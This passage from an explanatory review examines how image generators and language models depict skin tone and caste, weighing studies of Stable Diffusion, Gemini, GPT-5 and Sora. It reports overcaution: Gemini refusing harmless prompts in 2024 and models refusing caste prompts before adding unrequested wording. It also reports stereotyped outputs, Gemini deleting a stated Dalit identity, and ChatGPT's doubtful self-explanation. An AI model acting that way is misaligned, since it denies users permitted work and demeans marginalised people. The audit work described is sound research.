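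*Colorism as Marriage Capital* is based on interviews in 57 villages in Haryana, Rajasthan, West Bengal and Odisha, and its author summarised the results for The Society Pages. Dark skin and dowry demands left poor women, many of them Dalits, with little chance of marrying in their own communities, so they accepted proposals from men in distant parts of northern India, where there are too few women. Their husbands' families and neighbours then treated them worse because of their colour. Interviews can explain how this happens but can't establish how common it is.

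The preference for fair skin extends beyond marriage. CASI, a research centre on India at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey experiment in Delhi in which both dark-skinned and lighter-skinned voters were more likely to support a fair-skinned candidate. Poor and Dalit voters responded differently, apparently because they took dark skin as a sign that the candidate was of similar caste and class.

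In a hiring experiment, however, Vijaya and Bhullar found no statistically significant preference for lighter-skinned candidates. In *Colorism and Employment Bias in India*, they gave 275 participants the same résumés with photographs edited to make the candidate's skin lighter or darker. A sample of this size could miss a small preference, and rating invented applicants isn't the same as hiring real ones. Still, the study is the most direct test of hiring cited here, and it doesn't support the claim that light skin brings an advantage in every part of Indian life.

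Vijaya and Bhullar suggest that colour may matter more in marriage, family life and health. They also note that no public survey in India records respondents' skin tone, so researchers can't repeat the Trinidadian analysis there. They cite an earlier survey of Indian students by Mishra, in which 74% agreed that lighter-skinned people are more acceptable in society. Mishra writes that colour discrimination in India "hides behind various other variables", which would make it hard to detect in a single experiment.

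The kind of evidence differs in other regions. For Latin America, the study by Telles and colleagues covers education. In Africa, much of the research is about skin-lightening products. *Skin Color, Cultural Capital, and Beauty Products*, a study of Mumbai, reports that most quantitative work on who uses these products and why comes from sub-Saharan Africa. In China, Japan and Korea, light skin has long been a mark of beauty and status. But the use of creams and ideals of beauty are evidence of a preference for light skin, and weaker evidence about who gets a job or a loan.

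The argument about image generators concerns representational harm, so a preference for lighter skin is enough to support it. If a generator lightens the people it draws, its pictures carry the same message as a fairness cream advertisement in every country where people use it. Balestri cites experiments by Wolfe and Caliskan in which a generator started from a picture of a Black person and lightened the skin when the prompt mentioned national identity. Viewers in Lagos, Mumbai or São Paulo could recognise that change and its meaning without sharing the same racial categories.

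### Skin tone and stigma in Stable Diffusion

Skin tone can also reveal bias about groups that have no particular skin colour. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, tested this with 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, jobs and poverty. They asked for "a full color, front-facing photo of a person who" has one of these identities, in daylight against a neutral background. They generated 50 images per prompt with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, and used the same prompt without an identity for comparison.

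They measured lightness (L*) and hue. They also calculated the average colour of all the images for a prompt and how far individual images were from that average. A low figure means the generator gave everyone much the same skin tone. People find two skin tones very similar, or can't tell them apart, when the difference is below about 5.

The table gives the average lightness for some of the groups, and the colour difference for the newest version, SD XL.

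| Identity in the prompt | Lightness, v1.5 | Lightness, v2.1 | Lightness, XL | Colour difference, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 6.6 |
| Ethnicity (7 identities) | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 5.0 |
| Religion (4 identities) | 66.6 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 5.1 |
| Disease (20 identities) | 66.5 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 3.9 |
| Disability (11 identities) | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 4.1 |
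| Less than high school education | 70.3 | 60.2 | 63.3 | 4.9 |
| None | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 4.8 |

SD XL drew "working class or poor" people about 20 points darker than people with no stated identity, although the prompt didn't mention colour. That gap is about half the range that Cook and colleagues measured in real skin. In the two older versions, it was only 5 or 6 points. An auditor who didn't measure skin tone might have noticed that the people looked poor but missed that the generator had also made them darker.

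Wilson and colleagues conclude more broadly that newer versions increasingly associate stigma with dark skin, but their averages give this weaker support. SD XL's average lightness for all 93 identities was 57.4, barely below the 58.3 for people with no stated identity. Excluding the seven ethnic identities raises the average to 58.1, which almost eliminates the difference. People with disabilities or little schooling were shown with lighter skin than people with no stated identity. SD XL did darken poor people and some ethnic groups, most of all Black people, whose lightness fell from 45.9 in v2.1 to 32.7, but it did not darken stigmatised people in general.

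An average can also hide differences within a category. The four religious identities were atheist, fundamentalist Christian, Jewish and Muslim, and a generator might well give Muslims darker skin and atheists lighter skin.

The results for uniformity are similarly mixed. With SD XL, about 65% of the images of stigmatised people varied less in tone than the comparison images, and 67% were below the threshold of 5. The comparison images were also below it, at 4.8, so most images from SD XL had little variety in tone, whether or not they showed stigmatised people. Poor people had the most varied skin tones of any group, and also the darkest.

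Wilson and colleagues also report that the two newer versions drew multiracial people as "dark", meaning an L* of 60 or less. They interpret this as assigning people of mixed descent to the more stigmatised group. But by that cutoff, the average person drawn with no stated identity is also dark.

The prompts specified daylight, but Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may still have lit some identities differently. A poor person shown in dim light, for example, would be scored as having darker skin. Lighting alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points, though it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

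Dialect is a second example. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) paired 1,821 prompts in mainstream American English with versions that used a grammatical form common in African American English, such as leaving out "is" in "a man who is going to the store". Neither version mentioned race or colour. The researchers generated four images per prompt with an early version of Stable Diffusion and scored skin tone on the Monk scale. The change in grammar alone shifted the skin tones of the people in the images. The same request may therefore produce people with different skin tones depending on the user's dialect.

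In both cases the auditors started with a social category and used skin tone to find out how the generator depicted it. They had to name the category or write in the dialect to find each bias, so skin tone scores from neutral prompts wouldn't have revealed it.

### Convenience and importance

Critics can reply that auditors count skin tone because they can see it in an image, which doesn't make it the right thing to measure. Cho and colleagues, for example, say they reduced gender to two classes because people can't reliably judge a wider range from appearance. If auditors choose categories by what is visible, they will tend to overlook any group that can't be identified in a picture, however badly others treat it.

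Susanna Ricco, a software engineer who worked on the Monk scale at Google, says that the groups in a test should depend on how people experience technology, and should not be "purely decided based on mathematical convenience". Google says the simplest way to build the scale would have been to pick equally spaced colours from light to dark brown, but that this would have ignored how colourism has affected different communities. Monk says he drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, and on maps of skin tone and sunlight around the world, to choose the colours.

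The evidence on colourism is a better reply to the charge that skin tone is merely convenient to measure. People in many societies treat one another differently by skin tone, so auditors would have a reason to measure it even if it were difficult. Hardly any of the colourism studies compared skin tone with caste or religion, so they don't establish that it matters more than either in a given country. Convenience may still explain why far more audits measure skin tone than caste.

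### Gemini's images of February 2024

The other objection is about how developers use a measure of visible variety. In early February 2024, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). They also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

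The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

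A score for variety would not have caught the first mistake. A picture of German soldiers in 1943 with many different skin tones is false, but it would score very well on entropy or on distance from equal shares. The error also harms the people the tuning was supposed to include, because it puts Black men in the uniform of a regime that persecuted Black people.

Defenders can answer that the tuning was at fault and the measurement was sound. Raghavan separates open prompts, such as "someone walking a dog", from prompts about a particular kind of person or a historical setting, where the picture should match the request. Most skin tone audits use open prompts, for which a range of people is a reasonable standard. Historical prompts need a different reference distribution. The same failure could occur with any other axis; for example, a generator tuned to vary religion might put a Sikh turban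 on a Catholic bishop.

They can also point out that the original problem is still there. Two years later, Balestri's software labelled none of the people drawn by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as Black. This shows that developers can't assume the default has become varied, though it doesn't show that Google overreacted to the criticism, because the model Google paused was a different one. Balestri suspects that tuning for diversity may have caused Gemini's strong skew towards women. If so, the tuning overcorrected on gender and had little visible effect on race.

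These replies are convincing when auditors use the variety score to find problems, but less so when a developer uses it as a target, because the easiest way to raise the score is to add variety to every picture, whatever the user asked for.

### Skin tone alongside other measures

Few who defend skin tone as a measure think it is sufficient. Gustafson and colleagues warn that perceived skin tone "is not a proxy for race or ethnicity", and they also labelled hair type, age, gender presentation and headscarves, among other attributes. Cho and colleagues counted gender and clothing as well as skin tone. Heldreth says Google aims to learn from each piece of research, without trying "to tackle all of this complexity at once".

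Proponents claim that skin tone is the most practical measure to share between countries. An auditor can obtain it from the picture alone, at low cost and without assigning anyone a race, and it is linked to unequal treatment in many places. A good score means that the generator draws people with a range of skin tones, but not that it includes every group a society recognises or depicts them fairly.

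Wilson and colleagues decline to use skin tone as a substitute for race, and suggest that future work on race should draw on people's own experiences. Their 93 identities include no caste, although they do include living in a trailer park and having several facial piercings.

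## The case for measuring local categories, with caste as the main example

Research on fairness in AI typically leaves out caste, as Wilson and colleagues' list does. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues at Google Research reviewed the 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference in the field. Only a handful mentioned a country outside the West, and only one, on predictive policing in New Delhi, examined such a country in depth. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that the usual methods depend on American categories, data and law, and that auditors who apply them unchanged in India may miss much of the discrimination there.

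### American categories, data and law

Race and gender, the usual axes for measuring bias, dominate American public debate. Auditors can also find the data they need more easily in the United States. To test how software treats different names, they can take American names from census or social security records, but no comparable collection of Indian names was available. American postcodes are a rough guide to race because of past segregation, whereas a single Indian postcode can include both a slum and the expensive houses next to it. The same clue can also mean different things in different parts of India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that a rural owner is "the richest in town."

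The legal concepts are American too. Researchers have tried since the late 1960s to turn US anti-discrimination law into statistical tests. India has its own approach, a system of quotas called reservations, which nearly all the interviewees brought up as a possible basis for fairness in AI. An auditor following that idea might check whether a university's admissions software meets the quota for Dalits, even if selecting by exam marks alone would admit fewer of them.

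The argument rests on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, all with 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. Twenty-four lived in India. The team sorted the interviews into themes and also analysed news reports, policy papers and community media about Indian AI projects, starting with the biometric identity system Aadhaar in 2009. It then drew up seven axes for India and listed clues that software might use to infer each one.

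| Axis | Clues |
|---|---|
| Caste | Surname, skin tone, occupation, neighbourhood, language |
| Gender | Name, type of work, mobility outside the home |
| Religion | Name, neighbourhood, spending, work, language, clothing |
| Disability | Facial features, speech, body shape and movement, assistive devices |
| Class | Language, literacy, type of phone, rural or urban home |
| Gender identity and sexual orientation | Declared gender, name |
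| Ethnicity | Skin tone, facial features, mother tongue, state, name |

Sambasivan and colleagues treat skin tone as a clue to only two of the seven, caste and ethnicity, though elsewhere they add class. They consider its link with Indian groups weaker than its link with race. India has many dark-skinned Brahmins and light-skinned Dalits, so a generator could draw an even range of skin tones and still leave Dalits out.

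The Sanskrit word *varna* now translates as "colour", and some historians have concluded that caste began as a ranking by skin colour. In the doctoral dissertation *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, Ghosh (2026) reports that several modern scholars of the Vedas reject that conclusion because the word originally meant "category".

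Sambasivan and colleagues still take skin tone seriously. Many interviewees said that datasets contained too few people with dark skin. For example, police stations in eight Indian states used a face recognition service built on a Western model. Its makers had retrained the model on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias, but the stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. The photographs were local, yet a count of skin tones would have shown that they included too few dark-skinned people.

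Experts who work with marginalised groups can point to discrimination that a foreign auditor would overlook, but interviews with them can't establish how common each kind is, or which matters most. The team's five members also acknowledge that they all come from privileged classes or castes. They were writing about software for lending, policing and face recognition in January 2021, before image generators were in wide use, so other researchers had to find out whether their axes mattered in generated pictures.

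They also warn that adding Indian categories to a test can be "window dressing" if engineers remain distant from the communities concerned and people have no way to complain. They offer the seven axes as a starting point for testing models, and also recommend better data and giving those communities a say in what counts as fair.

Later researchers took up the point mainly for language models. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues note in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that most research on bias in these models has centred on identities like race and gender. They audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religion instead. *DECASTE* (2025) tests language models for caste bias in social and cultural life, the economy, education and politics. It found particularly high bias scores in comparisons of Dalits and Shudras with dominant castes.

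### Eighteen prompts about caste

Ghosh brought caste into the testing of image generators. The baseline prompt was "a front-facing image of a person from India". Ghosh avoided "an Indian person" because the generator might have drawn a Native American. Eight more prompts added "high-caste", "low-caste" or one of six group names: Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra, Dalit and Adivasi. Ghosh then repeated all nine with "at work" at the end, making 18 prompts. In January 2024, Ghosh used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images for each prompt, 1,800 in total.

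Ghosh compared the sets of images using CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects what the picture contains. Two photographs of clerks at desks should get similar lists even if one office has green walls and the other white. The similarity of two embeddings, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

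similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) score 15/25, or 0.60. Identical lists score 1. Ghosh compared each of the 100 baseline images with each of the 100 images for another prompt, then averaged the 10,000 scores. Ghosh compared the "at work" images with a separate baseline, images of a person from India at work.

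| Word added to the prompt | Similarity to baseline, portrait | Similarity to baseline, at work |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The scores follow almost the same order as the caste ranking. The generator drew high-caste people as faces against blurred or plain backgrounds, much as it did for the baseline. It often drew low-caste and Shudra people shirtless, in front of fields or mud houses, and it gave Adivasis face paint or bright neckwear. In 81% of the images for "Dalit" it drew a group, often apparently on a march, although the prompt asked for one person. For the dissertation, Ghosh also ran a face-counting program, which found an average of 2.91 faces per image for "Dalit" and about one for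 every other prompt.

Most of the Dalit pictures also contained a lot of blue, the colour of Dalit politics. Ghosh traces this to B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who led the drafting of India's constitution and was known for his blue suits. The generator's training pictures for the word "Dalit" evidently came largely from political events. These must have been earlier than the 2024 election rallies Ghosh mentions as a possible source, because the model dates from 2022.

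The "at work" images differed most in the kind of work they showed. In the baseline and high-caste sets, 77% to 81% of the images showed someone seated with a laptop, a keyboard or a notebook. The people in the low-caste, Shudra, Adivasi and Dalit sets had none of these. They laid bricks, carried sacks, swept streets or worked in fields. Across all 800 images for these four labels, with and without "at work", Ghosh found no collared shirts or other conventional signs of wealth.

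Ghosh accepts that most people in these groups live in villages and work in farming, so an accurate set of pictures could include many farm workers, but it would also include other people. India has Dalit professors and company owners, and from 2017 to 2022 it had a Dalit president, Ram Nath Kovind. If the generator had shown even one person in 200 in a collared shirt, the chance of finding none in 800 images would have been about 2%.

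A skin tone score would record none of these differences. In a picture of a Dalit march, Balestri's program would measure only the skin of the largest face. A clerk with a laptop and a man carrying bricks could easily get the same score.

The skin tones may also have differed, but Ghosh didn't measure them. In Wilson and colleagues' study, this version of Stable Diffusion gave poor people slightly darker skin, so if it treated Dalits as poor, it may have darkened their skin too. In focus groups for Ghosh's dissertation, Indian participants compared generated pictures of rich, middle-class and poor families. They noticed the size of the jewellery, the quality of the saris and who was smiling, and one also noticed that the poor had darker skin. A skin tone audit might therefore have detected part of the bias against Dalits, but it couldn't have shown what the bias consisted of.

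### Checking the similarity scores

Similarity falls when pictures differ in any way, including ways that have little to do with caste, and 19% of the Shudra portraits were in greyscale. If the colour ones matched the baseline as well as the Vaishya portraits did, at 0.71, the greyscale ones would have needed to average about 0.08 to bring the overall score down to 0.59. No set in the table scores anywhere near that low, so greyscale is very unlikely to explain the gap between Shudras and the higher castes. It could explain the small gap between "Shudra" and "low-caste".

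The crowds in the "Dalit" portraits matter more. "Dalit" scored 0.26 below "low-caste" in the portraits but only 0.09 below it at work, where the generator drew one person per image. Much of the drop to 0.37 therefore probably comes from the number of people. Ghosh argues that the crowds are themselves harmful, because they imply that Dalits are by default protesters rather than individuals. That is a fair point about the pictures, but the 0.44 from the "at work" images is a better measure than 0.37 of how differently the generator draws a single Dalit person.

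The 10,000 comparisons behind each score all reuse the same 200 images, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate pairs would. Ghosh nonetheless treats the number of comparisons as a sign that the gaps are significant. Ghosh also doesn't report how similar the baseline images are to one another. The score of 0.77 for "high-caste" would mean that the word changed almost nothing if two batches from the same prompt scored 0.78, but quite a lot if they scored 0.95.

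Ghosh also gives no count of collared shirts in the other 1,000 images, and plenty of rich Indians wear saris or collarless kurtas. The evidence about laptops and desks is firmer because Ghosh reports it for both sets of images, and few people would disagree about whether a picture contains a laptop.

The model was also out of date when Ghosh generated the images, because Stability AI had already released a newer version, SD XL. Commercial generators have changed a great deal since then. The study is good evidence that a widely used generator stereotyped caste-oppressed people, but it can't show whether generators in late 2026 do the same.

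### Castelessness as a default

Ghosh calls this pattern "castelessness", a term from Vaghela, Jackson and Sengers (2022). They argue that upper-caste people can present themselves as having no caste and owing their success to merit, while "lower-caste individuals are seen as still marked by caste". Colleagues may notice a Dalit engineer's caste but not a Brahmin engineer's. Similarly, in Ghosh's images, the person from India looks much like the Brahmin, and only the lower-caste people have visible signs of their position. Ghosh adds that researchers may not notice this, because most Indians who study image generators are probably upper-caste and the default will look normal to them.

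The scores may also be high because the generator learned hardly anything about the words "Brahmin" and "Vaishya", so adding them barely changed its usual picture of an Indian person. An auditor could check this by adding an irrelevant or made-up word to the prompt and seeing whether the score is again about 0.77. Under either explanation, low-caste words change the picture far more than high-caste ones do. But Ghosh's stronger claim, that the default Indian is upper-caste, requires ruling out the second explanation.

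Captions probably contribute to the pattern. Newspaper captions often mention caste when a photograph shows Dalit marchers, but rarely when it shows a Dalit accountant at her desk. A model that learns from captions would associate the word "Dalit" with protest and poverty, even if many Dalit accountants appear in its training pictures.

Ghosh also argues that a high-caste default misrepresents the country, because high-caste people were only 48% of the population in the last census. This figure, which the dissertation repeats, is unreliable. According to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, censuses up to 2011 counted no caste groups except Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, so they can't show the high-caste share. Ghosh cites C. Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census. Chandramouli writes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that the 2027 census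 is the first since independence to count other castes.

The true high-caste share of the population may well be lower. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits at 17%, Adivasis at 8% and Other Backward Classes at 40%, which leaves 35% for everyone else, including many Muslims and Christians. If these figures are roughly right, a high-caste default is even less representative than Ghosh thought.

India has no recent national count of caste. The last full one was in 1931, and the Mandal Commission still relied largely on it in 1980, according to South First's *Caste appears in Census 2027 questionnaire*. Bihar, Telangana and Karnataka have run their own surveys. The door-to-door count for the new census begins on 25 January 2027, as Ranjan reports in *Census 2027* (2026). Until its results appear, an auditor can't use national caste shares as a reference distribution the way US audits use census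 figures for race.

### GPT-5 and Sora

A later MIT Technology Review investigation, *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (Nilesh Christopher, 1 October 2025), tested newer commercial models. It begins with Dhiraj Singha, a sociologist who grew up in a Dalit neighbourhood in West Bengal. When he asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application that didn't mention his surname, it also gave him the surname Sharma, apparently based on the "s" in his email address.

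According to Ghosh's dissertation, which retells the case, ChatGPT said that Sharma was a common name among successful applicants. A chatbot's account of its own output is weak evidence of what caused it. Still, "Singha" fits an "s" as well as "Sharma" does, and ChatGPT chose a name associated with high castes.

Christopher then worked with Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate who researches AI safety, on a test modelled on academic fairness studies. They asked GPT-5 to complete sentences such as "The sewage cleaner is ___" with the name of a caste. Its answer was stereotypical in 80 of 105 sentences, or 76%.

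They also examined 400 images and 200 videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which could also make still images. The prompts paired the four varnas and Dalits with the words "person", "job", "house" and "behavior". For "a Brahmin job", Sora generated a light-skinned priest in white, reading scripture or performing a ritual. For "a Dalit job", it generated a dark-skinned man in stained clothes with a broom, standing in a manhole or holding rubbish. For "a Dalit behavior", three of the first ten images showed dalmatians or cats. The similar spelling of "Dalit" and "dalmatian" might be why dogs appeared, though it doesn't explain the cats.

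Here the stereotype did include skin colour. A skin tone score would have distinguished the priest from the man in the manhole, but it would not have recorded that the man was in a manhole. This partly supports using both measures. However, the prompts were artificial, since few people would ask for "a Dalit behavior".

OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about the findings and pointed to its published information on Sora.

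A July 2026 follow-up, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, covers only text. For it, the policy researcher David Sathuluri gave the same prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in the office, all three gave names typical of dominant castes, such as Amit Sharma. Sathuluri also asked for the name of a person doing manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India has banned. None of the models objected to the prompt. Grok answered Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is historically tied to communities forced into this work. Claude's answer, Ramesh Kumar, and Gemini's, Kabir Verma, are much weaker evidence of caste bias, because people of many castes use those surnames.

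Sathuluri also asked the models to polish professional biographies of people who described themselves as Dalit. Gemini removed "Dalit" from two of them, turning a "Dalit doctor" into one who treats "marginalized communities". Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it in another, while Grok usually kept it. A model can therefore harm Dalits by deleting a caste identity they chose to state, as well as by linking them to sewage. The article doesn't report how often Sathuluri repeated each prompt, so these answers may not be typical.

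The Center for the Study of Organized Hate calls for standard caste tests, including ones that change only the surname in a prompt, and for developers to publish the results. India has no binding requirement for such audits.

### Naming the caste in the prompt

The main objection to Ghosh's and Christopher's tests is that both put the caste in the prompt. A picture of "a Dalit person" shows what the model associates with the word, but most users probably never type the name of a caste. The skin tone audits with neutral prompts test who appears when a user asks for "a doctor", which these caste tests can't do.

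In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to measure caste, but they object that explicit labels leave out the implicit signs people usually recognise it by. They add that a portrait of one person can't show how people of different castes treat each other. Their own audit uses surnames and everyday scenes instead.

Defenders of the explicit prompts can answer that some users need them. A textbook publisher who wants a picture of a Dalit scientist has to name the caste, and a generator like the one Ghosh tested might well show a labourer instead. Wilson and colleagues used the same method for poverty and disability, so an auditor who accepts it there has little reason to reject it for caste. Comparing the images with a baseline also gives some indirect information about what the generator shows by default, provided it isn't ignoring the high-caste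 words.

The method is also practical because the auditor knows the caste from the prompt and never has to guess it from a face. Ghosh points out that Dalit people don't share a single look, and that collecting data labelled by caste could help someone build software that identifies people's caste and screens out their job applications. Comparing prompts doesn't require labelled photographs or a caste census. The auditor only needs to check whether adding "Dalit" to an ordinary request changes the clothes, setting or work in the picture.

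A generator could pass this test by ignoring the word "Dalit" and drawing the same office worker for every caste. It would score very well on similarity and avoid the stereotypes, but a user who asked for a Dalit wedding or an Ambedkar Day procession would get a picture with no sign of Dalit life. Gemini's polished biographies had a similar problem, since they showed no sign of their subjects' caste.

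## The case against any fixed list of categories

An auditor who adds caste to gender, race and skin tone still classifies each person separately. Singh and colleagues object to earlier caste audits because those audits treat caste as an identity category. They argue that caste consists of how people treat one another. Suppose a generator draws a Brahmin man and a Dalit man at an office lunch, both in pressed shirts, with the Dalit man serving the food. An auditor who scored each man's clothes, skin tone and setting might find no difference between them.

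### Caste as a relation

The idea is much older than AI. Ambedkar (1916), in *Castes in India*, wrote that "caste in the singular number is an unreality". When the Brahmins began to marry only among themselves, they shut everyone else out, which made the others into castes too. He also thought European scholars had exaggerated the role of skin colour in caste because of their own prejudices.

The anthropologist McKim Marriott (1968), in *Structure and Change in Indian Society*, tried to measure caste as a relation between groups. In 1951 and 1952 he lived in a village in Uttar Pradesh with 24 castes. He first hoped to predict their ranks from attributes such as diet, occupation and wealth, but gave up. Villagers ranked the Muslim castes, who openly ate meat, above the Hindu Washermen, who were becoming vegetarian. Three castes held three quarters of the land, so landholding couldn't explain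 how the other 21 ranked.

When villagers explained their rankings, they often talked about food. A caste that gave food to another ranked above it, unless the other caste also gave food in return. Marriott used grids to record which castes gave food to which, with separate entries for feast food, everyday food and the leftovers on dirty plates. For each kind, a caste gained a point for every caste it gave to and lost one for every caste it received from. With 23 other castes, scores could run from −69 to 69. The Brahmins scored 57 and the Bhangis, who swept the streets, scored −66.

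Separately, 24 men ranked the castes using cards. The food scores produced 12 ranks and the men's opinions produced 13. Nine of these matched, and the two rankings never reversed the order of any two castes. Some agreement was to be expected, because the men had food in mind when they ranked the castes, and Marriott filled part of the grid with what villagers said would normally happen.

A caste could also change its rank. The Goatherds bought good land cheaply in the 1930s, stopped taking everyday food as payment, and lent money to poor Brahmins on the secret condition that the Brahmins came to their feasts. Within two generations they had risen from the level of the Potters to the high castes. An auditor with a fixed list would have recorded them as Goatherds throughout and missed the change in rank.

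### Sixteen names and six activities

Singh and colleagues looked for such relations in generated pictures. They chose 16 Indian names in four groups: upper-caste names, lower-caste names, names with surnames used by various castes, and names with no surname. The names came from Wikipedia's list of Indian surnames and from the researchers' own lives, and included Muslim and Christian names.

Explicit caste labels like Ghosh's can trigger a model's safety rules, so Singh and colleagues used names instead. In an early trial, they had asked for "an Indian Balmiki caste person", using another spelling of Valmiki. Some models refused at first. After repeated requests they drew the person, but added words such as "dignified" and "respectful". The researchers object that the models added such words only for a lower-caste person, as if an upper-caste person's dignity needed no mention.

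The prompts covered food, education, neighbourhood, migration, worship and work. Each activity had one prompt for a single person and two for a pair. For worship, Gemini had to draw one person praying, two people praying together, and two people praying with one of them leading.

Sixteen names form 16 × 15 / 2, or 120, different pairs. The total number of images was therefore:

6 × (16 + 2 × 120) = 1,536

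In December 2025, Singh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Balestri also tested, to generate one image for each combination of a prompt with a name or pair. They had also planned to use DALL-E but couldn't afford it at $0.08 per image, about twice the price of Gemini.

They then used critical discourse analysis, a method of reading texts and images for the ways they present power as normal. The first author described some of the images, noting how each person looked, what they were doing, who else was there and where the scene was set. The team discussed the descriptions and grouped them into themes. They were looking for what they call "Brahmanical normativity", the everyday practices that make Brahmin life the standard and determine what other people deserve. For example, Indian families almost never hire lower-caste helpers for childcare, while upper-caste helpers don't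 clean the bathroom.

### What Gemini drew

Gemini often showed people at work even when the prompt asked only for a person "in a locality". It drew a person with an upper-caste name smiling on a clean street with flowers and fruit stalls. It drew a person with a lower-caste name (LC3 in the paper) in worn clothes on a dirty street, holding a broom. It drew a lower-caste Muslim in front of a meat shop and an upper-caste Muslim just standing in clean clothes.

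The status Gemini gave people without a surname varied. One carried a basket of fruit, another owned a shop, and a third had no work to do. In a picture about studying, the upper-caste person sat in a library with an electronic device, while a person with no surname sat on a classroom bench with a notebook. Singh and colleagues conclude that Gemini can place people in a hierarchy even when their names don't reveal their caste.

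In the pictures of meals, Gemini drew the upper-caste woman eating in a clean home and her lower-caste partner in a village shack. When her partner was an upper-caste Muslim, the two shared a table. The prompt may have encouraged Gemini to separate people, because it asked for each person to have a type of food from a traditional Hindu scheme that ranks food from pure to impure. But both pairs had the same prompt, so its wording alone can't explain why only one pair ate together.

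Singh and colleagues describe pictures of worship in which an upper-caste person and a person with no surname lead prayers while lower-caste people sit to one side. Other pairs that included a lower-caste name prayed at small village or street temples instead of large ones. Leading prayers matters because upper castes, mainly Brahmins, have historically kept the priesthood to themselves.

The most striking picture shows LC3 doing cleaning work near a banner that reads "Bhangi Colony". The banner marks the area as home to the Bhangi caste, which ranked last in Marriott's village and whose name many Indians use as an insult. Another picture has a misspelt sign about the value of cleaning.

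Gemini also put Hindu deities in the background of homes, schools and workplaces, and a red Hindu mark on people's foreheads, although the prompts included neither. Most Indians are Hindu, so some of this would be accurate. It is harder to defend when the person has a Muslim or Christian name, and two of the examples include a Christian name, according to the captions.

Singh and colleagues expect some readers to object that Gemini's pictures only show how Indians live. They answer that these pictures make poverty look like a trait of Dalits and leave out the people who kept them poor. They also say that Dalits make up 77% of India's manual labourers, but the article they cite gives that figure for manual scavengers, a much smaller group.

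### Other explanations for the pictures

A single image is weak evidence, whether it shows a street cleaner or a pale doctor. Singh and colleagues generated only one image per prompt for each name or pair, and they give no frequencies for most of their findings. They could have counted, since each name appears in 186 images, once alone and 30 times in a pair for each of the six activities. Readers would learn a lot from knowing whether LC3 held a broom in 5 of those images or in 150.

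LC3 also appears in many of the strongest examples, including the dirty street and the "Bhangi Colony" banner. If that surname is closely linked with sanitation work, these pictures show only what Gemini associates with it, and other lower-caste names might give milder results. Singh and colleagues keep the names secret because publishing them could help people identify and mistreat lower-caste families. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other auditors from repeating the test.

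Gender and word order could explain some of the contrasts. The upper-caste person who eats at home is a woman, and LC3, who eats in the street, is a man. In both examples where someone leads a prayer, the caption lists the leader first. Each pair was generated in only one order, so Gemini may have made whoever was named first the leader.

The prompts for neighbourhood and work also included a choice of options, which the paper doesn't list. If "cleaning" was one of them, Gemini chose that job from a list rather than coming up with it. The paper also has some labelling errors. The text describes two lower-caste people sitting beside the prayer leaders, but the captions list only one, along with a person who has no surname.

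The interpretations are also hard to prove wrong. When Gemini gives someone a job, Singh and colleagues take it as a sign that caste reduces people to their usefulness, but when it gives a person with no surname nothing to do, they take that as a sign that it has assigned the person a higher worth. They interpret the upper-caste woman's solitary meal as protecting her ritual purity, though many people eat alone at home.

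That last interpretation depends on the theory that purity is central to caste. Quigley (2002) explains in *Is a Theory of Caste still Possible?* that sociologists have tended to treat the concern with purity as a by-product of social ranking, and that scholars disagree even about whether caste is ancient or a product of colonial rule. In the village Marriott studied, purity explained only some of the food exchanges, and people also cared about honour and power.

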